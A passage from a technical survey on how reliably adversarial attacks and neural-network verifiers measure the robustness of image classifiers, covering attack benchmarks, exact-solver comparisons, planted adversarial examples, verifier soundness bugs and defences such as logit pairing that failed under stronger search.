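A larger pool of attacks gives a better reference point. Sheatsley and colleagues recombined components of well-known attacks, such as the loss function, the optimiser and the random start, into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. They compared each attack with the lower envelope of the pool, which is the lowest accuracy any attack achieved for a given budget. Across seven datasets, the ranking depended heavily on the dataset, how the attacker's budget was measured and whether the network had been adversarially trained, so an attack's win on one network is weak evidence that it will win on another.

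Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of about 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, and also compared the better ones on four ImageNet networks. Each implementation could make at most 2,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or one backward pass through the network. The benchmark counts these passes from outside the attack's code. Once an attack reaches the limit, the benchmark returns correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack can make no further progress. The benchmark also records the best adversarial example the attack visited, even if the attack would have returned a worse one.

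Attacks that run at a fixed perturbation budget ε need an additional search to find a small perturbation. The benchmark starts at some ε, doubles it after a failure or halves it after a success, and then narrows the range by binary search. It tries ten values of ε in all, so each run gets about 200 queries, or 100 gradient steps.

Cinà and colleagues measure quality with an "optimality" score. For each image, let d be the size of the perturbation that the attack found, and d* the smallest that any attack in the pool found. Let ε₀ be the largest d* among the test images. They define the score through areas under curves of robust accuracy, and for one network it works out as

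score = Σ max(ε₀ − d, 0) / Σ (ε₀ − d*)

where the sums run over the images that the network classifies correctly before the attack. An attack that matches the pool's best result on every image scores 100%, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0%. The overall score is the average over networks.

The formula does not include the true minimum. If every attack in the pool returned 0.5 for the one-dimensional model, d* would be 0.5, although the minimum is 0.2. An attack can also score high when its perturbations are noticeably larger than the pool's best. If d* averages a quarter of ε₀, an attack whose perturbations are all 10% larger than d* still scores about 97%. On the hardest image, d* is largest and equals ε₀, so that image contributes nothing to either sum and an attack can fail on it without losing points.

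These attacks had the highest scores in the May 2025 version:

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 98.0% |
| L2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9% | DDN, 98.6% |
| L∞ | targeted APGD, 97.6% | targeted APGD, 99.2% |

σ-zero is a gradient attack designed for the L0 norm. PDPGD (primal-dual proximal gradient descent) adjusts the perturbation and the penalty weight together. Targeted APGD aims at several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result. No attack scored 100%, so each one missed smaller perturbations that another attack found.

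Nearly all the top-ranked attacks normalise the gradient, so its length doesn't determine the step length, and none of the winners uses a fixed step size. The best attacks thus commonly adapt their step length, as Yao and colleagues' trust-region attack does, but that attack performed worse. On the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, one configuration of it fooled the network on every image with about 27 gradient computations per image and scored 87.6% in L2. A Carlini–Wagner implementation scored 96.0% with 999 gradient computations per image. On a recent adversarially trained network, the trust-region attack succeeded on at most 38.6% of images, including the 7.6% that the network already misclassified, while several Carlini–Wagner implementations succeeded on nearly all of them.

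The boundary-following attack of Brendel and colleagues was among the worst, with an L2 score of 30.9%. The problem was probably its starting points, not its steps. On the ordinarily trained network, the tested implementation made hundreds of forward passes but no backward passes, so it apparently never found a misclassified point to start from. On a network where it usually found one, it scored 78.5% in L2 and 90.7% in L∞.

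Scores could differ more between implementations of the same attack than between the leading attacks. On ImageNet, APGD from the library AdvLib scored 95.9% in L2, and the original code scored 36.2%. Cinà and colleagues observe that the two use different loss functions. In L1 on CIFAR-10, they report 90.9% for the original APGD and 26% for the version in the library ART, a gap they attribute to ART's five random starts. If every start runs to the end, five starts use as many queries on two perturbation budgets as one start uses on ten, so the search runs out of queries before it reaches small perturbations.

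Restarts are unlikely to explain the whole difference. The 90.9% score came from a version of APGD adapted to the L1 norm, while the general version in AdvLib, with one start, averages about 81% over the same five networks. Cinà and colleagues found the explanation by reading the code, and they do not report running ART's version with a single start. But under a query limit, restarts do leave fewer steps for the rest of the search.

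The benchmark's scores may be unreliable for attacks that often fail. On the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network in L2, the APGD implementation in the TorchAttacks library made one forward pass and no backward passes. Its success rate was 5.2%, the share of images that the network misclassifies without any attack. Its score should be zero under the formula, but the benchmark lists 66.2%. The leading attacks succeed on nearly every image, so whatever caused this error probably affects their scores much less.

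## Experiments that compare attacks with a computed minimum

The smallest perturbation that a pool of attacks finds is only an upper bound on the true minimum. If a network is small enough for an exact solver, researchers can compute the minimum and measure how far an attack's result is above it.

### Ninety searches on a small digit classifier

The Reluplex searches of Carlini and colleagues, which start from Carlini–Wagner perturbations, gave one of the first such measurements in 2017. Their small MNIST classifier was 97% accurate. They ran the 90 searches (ten images, nine target classes each) on this network and again on a version that they had trained on adversarial examples. These are the results for the searches that finished:

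| Network and norm | Finished | Attack, mean distance | Minimum, mean distance | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The last column averages the gaps of the individual searches, so it doesn't match the gap between the two means. Carlini and colleagues disregard the second row because so few searches finished. In the other rows, the attack was within about 12% of the minimum on average, and they conclude that iterative gradient attacks are good enough to base adversarial training on, at least for this dataset.

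In many cases the error was much larger than the average, with the minimal perturbation 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's. The attack's perturbation was then 1.4 to 1.7 times the minimum. On the ordinary network in L∞, the mean gap was 11.6%, so at most 14 of the 38 finished searches can have had gaps that large.

Carlini and colleagues attribute these cases to local minima. When they first took a small step from the clean image towards the minimal perturbation, descent found that perturbation. Random steps before the descent did not help much. The better basin therefore seems to begin near the clean image but to cover few directions. In the 784-pixel space of MNIST images, a random step typically moves only about 1/28 of its length along any given direction, so it makes little progress towards the minimum. An attacker can't aim the step well without already knowing the minimal perturbation.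 Carlini and colleagues don't report the number of random steps they tried or their length, so their result doesn't show how many restarts would have been enough.

If the gap was large for one target class, it was often large for other targets of the same image too. For the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the minimal L∞ perturbations were 21% to 47% smaller than the attack's. In the most extreme cases, descent first moved away from the minimal perturbation for most of the targets.

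This weakens the case for targeting every wrong class instead of finding better starting points. If the perturbation found for each target can shrink by at least 21%, then so can the smallest of the nine, which is the one the attacker keeps. It also means that the 90 searches are much less informative than 90 independent ones would be, because they involve only ten images.

### The searches that timed out

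The solver mostly finished the searches in which an adversarial example was close, so the finished searches are not a random sample. On the ordinary network in L∞, the published averages imply that the attack's mean distance was about 0.078 for the 52 searches that timed out, compared with 0.042 for those that finished.

Including the time-outs lowers the mean improvement from 11.6% to 6.0%, but this is not evidence that the attack is better. The unfinished searches had improved on the attack by about 2% on average when time ran out, and more time could only have increased that figure.

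Comparisons between the two networks were more reliable than the distances themselves. For the 35 searches that finished on both, adversarial training raised the attack's mean distance from 0.042 to 0.18 and the true mean from 0.039 to 0.165. The attack therefore put the benefit at a factor of 4.3, and the correct factor was 4.2. The errors cancelled because the attack overestimated both distances by a similar percentage. They would not cancel if a defence misled the attack on one network only. (The average also conceals some losses, since adversarial training made the minimal perturbation smaller in 7 of the 35 cases.)

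### How many vulnerable images PGD misses

An attack that finds perturbations slightly larger than necessary fails at a fixed budget only on images whose minimal perturbation is just within that budget. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, counted these failures for PGD. For each of five networks, they determined whether each of the 10,000 MNIST test images had an adversarial example within the L∞ budget. In the table, an image is vulnerable if the network classifies it correctly but such an example exists.

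| Network | Budget | Clean error | Error under PGD | True error | Vulnerable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, adversarially trained | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 71 (12%) |
| Convolutional, certifiably trained | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 27 (11%) |
| Same design, trained for 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 114 (18%) |
| Same design, trained for 0.3 | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 309 (21%) |
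| Same design, trained for 0.4 | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 976 (43%) |

An evaluator wants to know how likely an image is to be robust when PGD fails on it. Of the images that survived PGD, only 0.3% had an adversarial example within the budget in the second row, compared with 16% in the last row.

Tjeng and colleagues also grouped the vulnerable images by the size of their minimal perturbation. PGD nearly always succeeded when the minimal perturbation was small, but its success rate dropped sharply as the minimum approached the budget. They attribute this to the size of the basins. If the nearest adversarial example is barely within the budget, adversarial examples probably take up little of the allowed region, and few starting points lead to them. In the one-dimensional model, where the minimal perturbation is 0.2, a random start likewise succeeds 26% of the time at a budget of 0.21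 but 39% at 0.45.

Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this weakness by training a network so that many of its minimal perturbations fall just inside the budget, which would make it appear more robust to PGD than it is. But their PGD used a single random start per image, and a stronger attack would presumably have missed fewer images.

On larger networks, solver time-outs leave some uncertainty in these figures. When the solver had 20 minutes per image, PGD missed between 15% and 18% of the vulnerable images on a convolutional CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, and between 18% and 23% on a residual network at 8/255. On one MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons, the solver timed out on 16% of the images, and PGD missed at least 28% of the vulnerable images, possibly more than twice that share.

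### AutoAttack against current verifiers

Both sides of the comparison have improved since then. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, published in June 2026, reports results for AutoAttack and the complete verifier α,β-CROWN on convolutional networks with seven layers. If AutoAttack fails on an image, a series of increasingly precise verifiers tries to prove that the image is robust, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The paper trains each certifiable network with the help of an adversarially trained one of the same design, which allows a comparison between the two kinds of training:

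| Dataset and L∞ budget | Certifiable network: accuracy under AutoAttack | Proved robust | Difference | Adversarially trained network: accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.55% | 98.53% | 0.02 | 98.97% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 94.64% | 93.98% | 0.66 | 93.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 | 72.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 | 41.99% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.95 | 33.16% |

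The difference is the share of images for which AutoAttack found no adversarial example and the verifier could not prove robustness. It may include images for which the verifier found an adversarial example, since the paper doesn't report these separately. AutoAttack can have missed vulnerable images only within this share, which on MNIST with a budget of 0.1 is at most two images out of 10,000.

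The limits are looser on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, AutoAttack fooled the network on 17.00% of the images and missed at most another 0.85%, which is 5% of the vulnerable images. At 2/255, it could have missed up to 23% of the vulnerable images. The limit is probably looser at 2/255 because the loss term that makes the network easier to certify had a weight of only 0.01 in training, compared with 0.5 at 8/255.

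Attacks and proofs can rank two training methods in opposite orders. In a comparison on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, an earlier method, CC-DIST, had 69.97% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 68.38% for the new method. But α,β-CROWN proved robustness for only 59.80% of the images with CC-DIST, against 65.20% with the new method. Each method's true robust accuracy lies between its two figures, and these ranges overlap, so either method could be more robust.

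Ladner and colleagues count undecided images directly, as those on which α,β-CROWN timed out after looking for both a proof and a counterexample. The undecided share ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across their six networks. Widening the network raised it from 6.6% to 14.3% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but made almost no difference at 8/255. On the wide network at 2/255, the solver found adversarial examples for about 10.8% of the images, a smaller share than it left undecided.

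### Networks with almost no proofs

The undecided share is far larger for the adversarially trained networks in the table. The verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds per image, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports certified accuracy of about zero. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy near zero would leave about 42% of the images undecided at 8/255 and 72% at 2/255.

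However, ten images are a small sample. By the same calculation as for failed restarts, zero successes in ten attempts is consistent with a provable share of up to 26%. Even if the share were that high, at least 16% of the CIFAR-10 images would remain undecided at 8/255.

At 8/255, the adversarially trained network's accuracy under AutoAttack is five points higher than that of its certifiable counterpart, but this does not prove that it is more robust. The certifiable network's true robust accuracy lies between 35.84% and 36.69%. The adversarially trained network's true robust accuracy is at most 41.99%, but it has no useful lower bound.

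A faster, incomplete verifier would give a lower bound on the minimal perturbation, but probably a loose one. Tjeng and colleagues compared several such verifiers with the exact minimum on small MNIST networks with standard training. Under the L∞ norm, the best lower bound was less than half the exact minimum. Even a nearly optimal attack can therefore find a perturbation much larger than such a bound.

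### Nearest neighbours and tree ensembles

Solvers can also compute the minimum perturbation for some classifiers other than neural networks. The simplest nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the label of the closest training example. The inputs closest to a particular example form a convex region with flat sides, so finding the smallest L2 perturbation that reaches it is a quadratic programme. The exact minimum is the smallest solution found by solving one such programme for every training example of another class.

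Sitawarin and Wagner used this method, which Yang and colleagues had proposed, to check gradient attacks on images of threes and fives. They had 1,000 training examples of each digit. The table gives the mean L2 perturbation for classifiers that take a vote among the k nearest examples:

| Method | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact search of all regions | 2.475 | not feasible | not feasible |
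| Search of nearby regions only | 2.475 | 2.986 | 3.247 |
| Earlier gradient attack | 3.434 | 3.913 | 3.976 |
| Improved gradient attack | 2.748 | 2.967 | 3.091 |

For k = 1, the earlier gradient attack overestimated the minimum by 39% and the improved one by 11%. The exact search took about 30 hours and the improved attack five minutes. The number of regions grows exponentially with k, so the exact search becomes intractable for larger k. The search of nearby regions matched the exact mean for k = 1, but that result was a poor guide to k = 5, where its perturbations were 5% larger than those of the improved gradient attack.

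Tree ensembles combine the outputs of many decision trees. A mixed-integer programme can find the exact smallest perturbation that changes an ensemble's prediction, but it is slow for large models. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020) reports that its attack found perturbations very close to this minimum and ran 1,000 to 80,000 times faster than the programme on some large models. This is encouraging for specialised attacks but has little bearing on gradient descent, because a tree ensemble's output is constant between thresholds and so provides no useful gradient.

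### From small networks to large ones

Evaluators cannot use the 12% gap that Carlini and colleagues measured as a correction factor for larger networks. On the larger MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against L∞ attacks, the comparison by Brendel and colleagues showed that the median Carlini–Wagner perturbation in L2 was at least 2.8 times the true median. The norm and training differ from those in the small-network experiment, but they will in most other evaluations too.

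Networks with known minima are also unusual, because most were trained in ways that make proofs easier. The residual network that Tjeng and colleagues tested has 107,496 neurons, but on average fewer than 2% could switch within the budget, so there are far fewer affine pieces to search than you would expect from its size. PGD still missed about a fifth of the vulnerable images. It may miss more on networks where many neurons can switch, but solvers time out on those networks, so nobody can count the misses.

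Adversarial training had opposite effects on verification at different scales. In Carlini and colleagues' experiment, it raised the number of L∞ searches that finished from 38 to 81. They could not explain the increase, and found no significant difference in how many neurons switched between the clean image and the adversarial example. But on today's seven-layer networks, α,β-CROWN can prove almost nothing after adversarial training without a certification term.

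Carlini and colleagues propose applying a defence to a network small enough for an exact solver and checking whether the minimal perturbations grow. They argue that a defence that fails on a large dataset will probably fail on a small one too. The same experiment measures how far attacks overestimate the minimum under that defence. If the gap is large on the small network, there is good reason to distrust the attack on the full-size one. A small gap is weaker evidence, because the larger network may have poor local minima that the small one lacks.

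## Tests with adversarial examples planted in advance

When an attack finds nothing, an evaluator usually can't tell whether the model is robust or the search is weak. To test the search, the evaluator can run it on a model built with a planted adversarial example. If the search finds nothing there, it has failed. Because the evaluator already knows an adversarial example exists, the test doesn't need an exact solver and also works on problems that are too hard for one.

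The cryptographic backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues are also planted examples, with a proof that efficient searches will not find them. The tests below have no such proof, so a better search may find their planted examples.

### Hiding an example by training

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to catch errors in neural network verifiers. They wanted problems where the network is not robust but the attacks that verifiers try first find no adversarial example. They trained 26 small networks, each on 20 random inputs with random labels from two classes. For each of ten of these inputs, they chose a random nearby point to become an adversarial example. The L∞ budget is 0.2 or 0.5, and the planted perturbation changes every coordinate by 98% to 100% of the budget, so the planted point lies near a corner of the allowed box. The inputs have only 10, 25 or 75 coordinates.

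Training minimises the sum of two losses. The first applies to the planted points. If g(z) is the margin at a planted point z, the loss there is

max( g(z) + 0.01, 0 )

(The printed formula takes the correct class's score at a different point, apparently by mistake.) This loss is positive until the margin falls to −0.01 and zero below that, so it does not push the error higher once the margin is below −0.01. Zhou and colleagues found that a larger error tends to make the planted point easier for attacks to find.

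The second loss is adversarial training on all 20 inputs. In each of 5,000 rounds, PGD with up to 150 restarts of 150 steps searches for a bad perturbation of each input, and training corrects the network there. Training on the newest perturbations often undid earlier corrections, so Zhou and colleagues kept the perturbations from the last 300 rounds and trained on all of them together.

They tested both devices on a network with one convolutional layer. The table gives the average number of planted examples, out of ten, that stayed hidden from attacks:

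| Budget and input size | No margin cap | Cap, last 10 rounds | Cap, last 100 rounds | Cap, last 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 25 coordinates | 1.2 | 0 | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| 0.2, 75 coordinates | 1.2 | 0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.5, 25 coordinates | 0.4 | 0 | 3.6 | 7.4 |
| 0.5, 75 coordinates | 0 | 0 | 6.6 | 5.8 |

Ordinary adversarial training, which uses only the newest perturbation, hid none. Well-hidden examples are therefore not easy to produce, even on purpose.

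After training, the 26 networks misclassified all 260 planted points. Zhou and colleagues then attacked each input with AutoAttack and with 1,000 restarts of PGD, each 5,000 steps long. They discarded the planted examples near 54 inputs because the attacks found them. On each of the other 206 inputs, PGD found no adversarial example after five million gradient steps in at most 75 dimensions.

So heavy restarting can fail on a trained network, even a very small one. The benchmark doesn't show how often this happens on ordinary networks, because Zhou and colleagues kept only the examples that the attacks had missed. Before this selection, the attacks had missed 79% of the examples, but the researchers had trained those networks to resist PGD.

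The attacks also found no adversarial examples near the 260 inputs without a planted one. In total, the attacks failed on 466 inputs. At least 44% of these were not robust, but the attack results do not distinguish them from the rest.

### Why a thousand restarts were not enough

For two of the networks, Zhou and colleagues measured how far the planted points are from the decision boundary. The mean L∞ distance was 0.00026 for a convolutional network with a budget of 0.5 and 0.00073 for a vision transformer with a budget of 0.2. They used PGD to search for the nearest correctly classified point, so these figures are upper bounds on the true distances.

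They attribute the attacks' failure to these small distances, but a thin adversarial region can still be easy to find. In the one-dimensional model with a budget of 0.2001, the adversarial points lie between 0.2 and 0.2001. A quarter of random starts still reach them, because the margin decreases from 0.1 towards these points and the projection stops the run at the edge of the budget.

The planted regions probably lack both advantages. Whenever PGD reached a planted point during training, the second loss raised the margin where PGD had ended up. This would have shrunk the basin of attraction until PGD rarely hit it. The planted points also lie slightly inside the box. With a budget of 0.5 and 25 coordinates, the nearest corner is typically almost 0.01 away in L∞ distance, about 37 times the measured distance to the boundary. A run may therefore overshoot the adversarial region if the projection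 pushes it into that corner or if it takes steps of 0.01.

Restarts can't easily make up for a small basin, even in these low dimensions. Suppose descent reaches a planted point from a region half as wide as the budget in every coordinate, which is a generous assumption. With 10 coordinates, a random start falls in that region with probability 1/1,024, and at least one of 1,000 restarts succeeds 62% of the time. With 25 coordinates, the probability drops to about one in 34 million, and at least one of 1,000 restarts succeeds only 0.003% of the time.

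### Found examples and false proofs

Exact solvers don't depend on basins of attraction, so in principle they should find every planted example. Zhou and colleagues gave four verifiers 100 seconds per problem. They tested α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT in two versions each, one that splits the problem on neurons and one that splits the input box, and Marabou in its 2023 and 2024 versions. They report percentages, from which one can work out these counts:

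| Verifier | Planted examples found | False proofs of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 6 | 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 10 | 4 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 0 |
| Marabou 2023 | at least 3 | 29 |
| Marabou 2024 | at least 3 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT thus found at most 5% of the 206 examples. Some of the published percentages look much higher. For instance, α,β-CROWN found 65% on networks with sigmoid activations, but this is an average over two networks, one of which has a single planted example. The count is 4 out of 11. In most cases, the verifiers neither found the planted example nor claimed a proof.

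The false proofs by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT all concern two networks with an average-pooling layer, which replaces patches of its input with their averages. Both tools compute their bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, which computed them as if patches never overlapped and the step from one patch to the next always equalled the patch width. In these two networks the step and the width differ, so the library computed wrong bounds without warning. Its developers have since fixed the error.

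Comparing the two tools would not have exposed this bug, because both "proved" the same ten false statements when they split on neurons. Agreement between verifiers is weak evidence if they share code.

Marabou's 29 false proofs concern one network with tanh activations and two vision transformers. Its developers suspect a fault in how it works with Gurobi's quadratic solver, but the cause remains unknown. The 2023 version had already reported proofs for every problem in a competition benchmark of vision transformers. None of the participants could produce a counterexample, and the organisers only later found that the reported proofs were unsound.

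A verifier with no false proofs on this benchmark may still have serious bugs, because it can't give a false proof on a problem that is too hard for it. PyRAT, for example, proved nothing on the average-pooling networks, not even for the inputs without planted examples.

Zhou and colleagues also built deliberate faults into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and ran them on four of the networks. One fault shrinks the budget and the bounds on each neuron by a chosen fraction. Shrinking the budget by just over 2% excludes the planted point, so a capable verifier could then give a false proof. However, the first false proof appeared only at 26% to 50%, depending on the network, presumably because the problem was still too hard to verify at smaller reductions. Another fault makes branch and bound drop some of its cases at random in every round, and it had to drop at least 38% of them before a false proof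 appeared. The benchmark can therefore miss quite large errors.

### Planted examples in the verification competitions

The α,β-CROWN team entered a new version of SoundnessBench in the 2025 verification competition. It has 50 problems, all with counterexamples, and Kaulen and colleagues list it with about 12,000 inputs, far more than the original networks have. Only three of the seven tools appear in the results. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one cost 150:

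| Tool | Counterexamples found | Claimed proofs | Points, no tolerance | Points, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| NeuralSAT | 30 | 12 | 420 | −1,500 |
| CORA | 0 | 18 | 180 | −2,700 |

Every problem has a counterexample, so all 30 claimed proofs are wrong. Yet under the strict rule, both the proofs and the α,β-CROWN counterexamples that contradict them earned full credit. The organisers counted a proof as wrong only if a submitted counterexample still violated the property when they ran the network themselves, and rounding had apparently made some violations disappear. With a tolerance of one millionth, the same 30 proofs counted as errors. Kaulen and colleagues don't say whether the errors came from rounding inside the tools or from bugs.

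α,β-CROWN had a perfect result on this test, but it found at most ten examples in the original benchmark. Its search may have improved by then, or the examples in the new network may be easier to find. The tool's developers also designed the test, which may have helped. Examples that were hidden from the searches tried so far may still be found by other searches.

Another benchmark in the same competition has known answers but wasn't designed to hide them from attacks. Edoardo Manino generated 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, with up to 100 variables each, and encoded them as networks with one hidden layer. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA answered all 100 correctly, so these random formulas are evidently far from the worst case. PyRAT found all 50 counterexamples but only 9 of the 50 proofs. SobolBox, which relies on sampling, found 10 counterexamples and gave 33 wrong or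 unsupported answers.

Kaulen and colleagues planned to explore using known answers as the ground truth in later competitions. The only error Ladner and colleagues recorded for α,β-CROWN in 2026 involved a planted counterexample, but that year's rules still relied on the tools to submit counterexamples. If no tool finds a planted counterexample, only someone who already knows the answer can spot a false proof.

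### Testing the attack behind a published evaluation

Planted examples can also check the attack that researchers used to evaluate a defence. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, alter the defended classifier so that an adversarial example must exist, then run the original attack on it. Unlike Zhou and colleagues, they don't try to hide the example from strong attacks. For each clean image, the usual version of the test goes as follows:

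1. Draw 999 random points from inside the budget, keeping a small distance from its surface, and one random corner of the L∞ box.
2. Run the clean image and all these points through the defended network, up to its last hidden layer.
3. Replace the final layer with a new linear one that has two classes. Train it to put the corner in one class and everything else in the other. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
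4. Attack the new classifier from the clean image, with the original evaluation's code and settings.

The corner is within the budget and the new classifier gives it a different class from the clean image, so it is an adversarial example. The hidden layers don't change, so any obstacle they pose to gradients remains. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new layer to give its scores the same range as the original ones, because some attacks fail only when scores are very large or very small. Finally, they move the decision boundary almost up to the corner, which leaves less room for other adversarial examples and makes the test harder.

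The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and an attack needs 0.95 to pass. As a control, Zimmermann and colleagues also try 200 random points inside the budget and 200 random corners. If this random search succeeds about as often as the attack, the test is too easy to be very informative.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images. The original evaluations of 11 defences failed the test. Later attacks had already broken nine of those 11, and the team broke the other two.

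One of those two was a training method by Sarkar and colleagues. The original attack scored 0.04, missing the planted example on 96% of images. The evaluation code let the network's batch-normalisation statistics change during the attack, so the attack altered the model being tested. With the statistics fixed and 75 PGD steps instead of 20, the score rose to 1.0. On the actual defence, the corrected attack lowered robust accuracy from the reported 60.15% to at most 1%.

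The other, by Yang and colleagues, adds a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, so an attack has to fool both the classifier and the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues run the test twice for such defences. They first plant a corner that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass this version, because the detector may rarely reject anything in the new problem. So the second time, they plant a corner that the detector rejects, and the attack has to find an input that is both misclassified and rejected. The original attack on this defence ignored the detector and scored 0.26 and 0.63. A new attack that accounted for the detector scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

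Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked, but the researchers had set it to move away from the class the network predicted instead of the correct class. On images the network already misclassified, the attack could correct the mistake. The test can't detect this error because the altered classifier always classifies the clean image correctly. In the other, random search succeeded on more than 75% of the images, and Zimmermann and colleagues couldn't make the test any harder.

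An attack can fail the test and still be useful. For four of the 13 defences, the stronger attack that broke the defence also scored below 0.95. These attacks may be weaker than they could be, or the altered classifier may be harder to attack than the original. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that an overly hard test can make an attack look weaker than it is. They recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time, then checking that random search still does much worse.

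All 13 defences turned out to be much weaker than reported, so the failure rate of 11 out of 13 shouldn't be taken as typical of published evaluations. The sample also doesn't show how accurate evaluations would do on the test.

Zimmermann and colleagues describe passing as a necessary condition for a reliable evaluation, not a sufficient one. The ten-coordinate model shows how an attack can pass and still miss the adversarial example in the original classifier. Suppose its last hidden layer passes on every xᵢ and every ReLU(xᵢ − 0.1), and the test plants the corner with coordinates 0.3sᵢ, where each sᵢ is +1 or −1. If the random inner points stay within 95% of the budget, a final layer with the margin

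2.925 − Σ sᵢxᵢ

separates them from the corner, because the sum is 3 at the corner and at most 2.85 at the inner points. This margin slopes down towards the planted corner from everywhere in the box, so PGD always succeeds. The 200 random corners include the planted one only 18% of the time, so the test isn't trivially easy either. PGD passes with a perfect score, yet on the original margin a random start succeeds with a probability of only 0.0017%. The weights in the original final layer create the bad local minimisers, and the test replaces that layer.

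## Case reports of defences that failed under stronger search

When someone breaks a published defence, their attack finds adversarial examples that an earlier attack missed on the same problem. Comparing the two attacks can show what the earlier search lacked.

Such failures have three common causes. The original attack may have used too few starts or steps, followed a poor objective or a masked gradient (one that doesn't help locate adversarial examples), or left out part of the defence. More restarts fix only the first problem, because each restart repeats the other two.

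### Logit pairing on ImageNet

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed a variant of adversarial training. For each training image x and an adversarially altered copy x′, they add the penalty

λ · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²

where f is the vector of class scores, also called logits. The penalty pulls the scores of the two images together. On ImageNet, with an L∞ budget of 16/255, they reported 27.9% accuracy under attack. Their adversarial training without the penalty reached 3.9%, and the best earlier defence 1.5%.

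The evaluation used eight attacks, each aimed at a particular wrong class, with at most 10 steps of at most 2/255. Ten steps can move a pixel by at most 20/255, but the allowed range for each pixel is up to 32/255 wide. A run that starts near one end of a range that wide cannot reach the other end.

Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, raised the number of PGD steps in the evaluation code released by Kannan and colleagues from 20 to 100, and accuracy fell significantly. They then ran their own PGD attack for up to 1,000 steps. It reduced accuracy to 0.6%, and the network chose the attacker's target class for 98.6% of the images. When any wrong class counted as a success, accuracy was 0.1%.

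Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss on a plane through each image. Around some images, the defended network's loss surface was bumpier than an ordinary network's, and lower close to the image. PGD needed more steps to converge on the defended network, but the adversarial examples were still there, and at 16/255 both networks ended with an accuracy of roughly zero.

Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said that the 27.9% came from other models, which they had not released. The two accuracies may therefore belong to different networks, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the stronger attack.

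### Ten thousand restarts

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, measured the effects of better steps and more restarts separately. They included two cheaper methods that Kannan and colleagues had proposed. Clean logit pairing pulls together the scores of two random unaltered images, and logit squeezing penalises large scores. Neither uses adversarial examples in training. The table gives accuracies on 1,000 MNIST images with an L∞ budget of 0.3:

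| Training method | 40 steps of 0.01, 1 start | 200 steps of 0.196, 1 start | 200 steps of 0.196, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

For the first two methods, better steps and more restarts both mattered. Among images that survived one well-tuned run against clean logit pairing, 10,000 starts found adversarial examples for 86%, compared with only 5% for adversarial training.

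The loss surfaces help explain the difference. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around each image along two random directions and found many local maxima for clean logit pairing. A step of 0.196 is about two-thirds of the budget, so it can jump past local maxima that trap a search with steps of 0.01. On some images, only a few of the 10,000 runs reached a final loss of −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. At that loss, the correct class has a probability of 10%, so with ten classes another class must be at least as likely.

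They describe this as a kind of gradient masking, but the gradients weren't necessarily wrong, since a correct gradient can still lead an attack to a poor local maximum. SPSA, an attack that estimates its direction from the network's outputs, reduced the accuracy of a network trained with logit squeezing to 54.1%. That made it stronger than PGD with default settings but weaker than one well-tuned PGD run.

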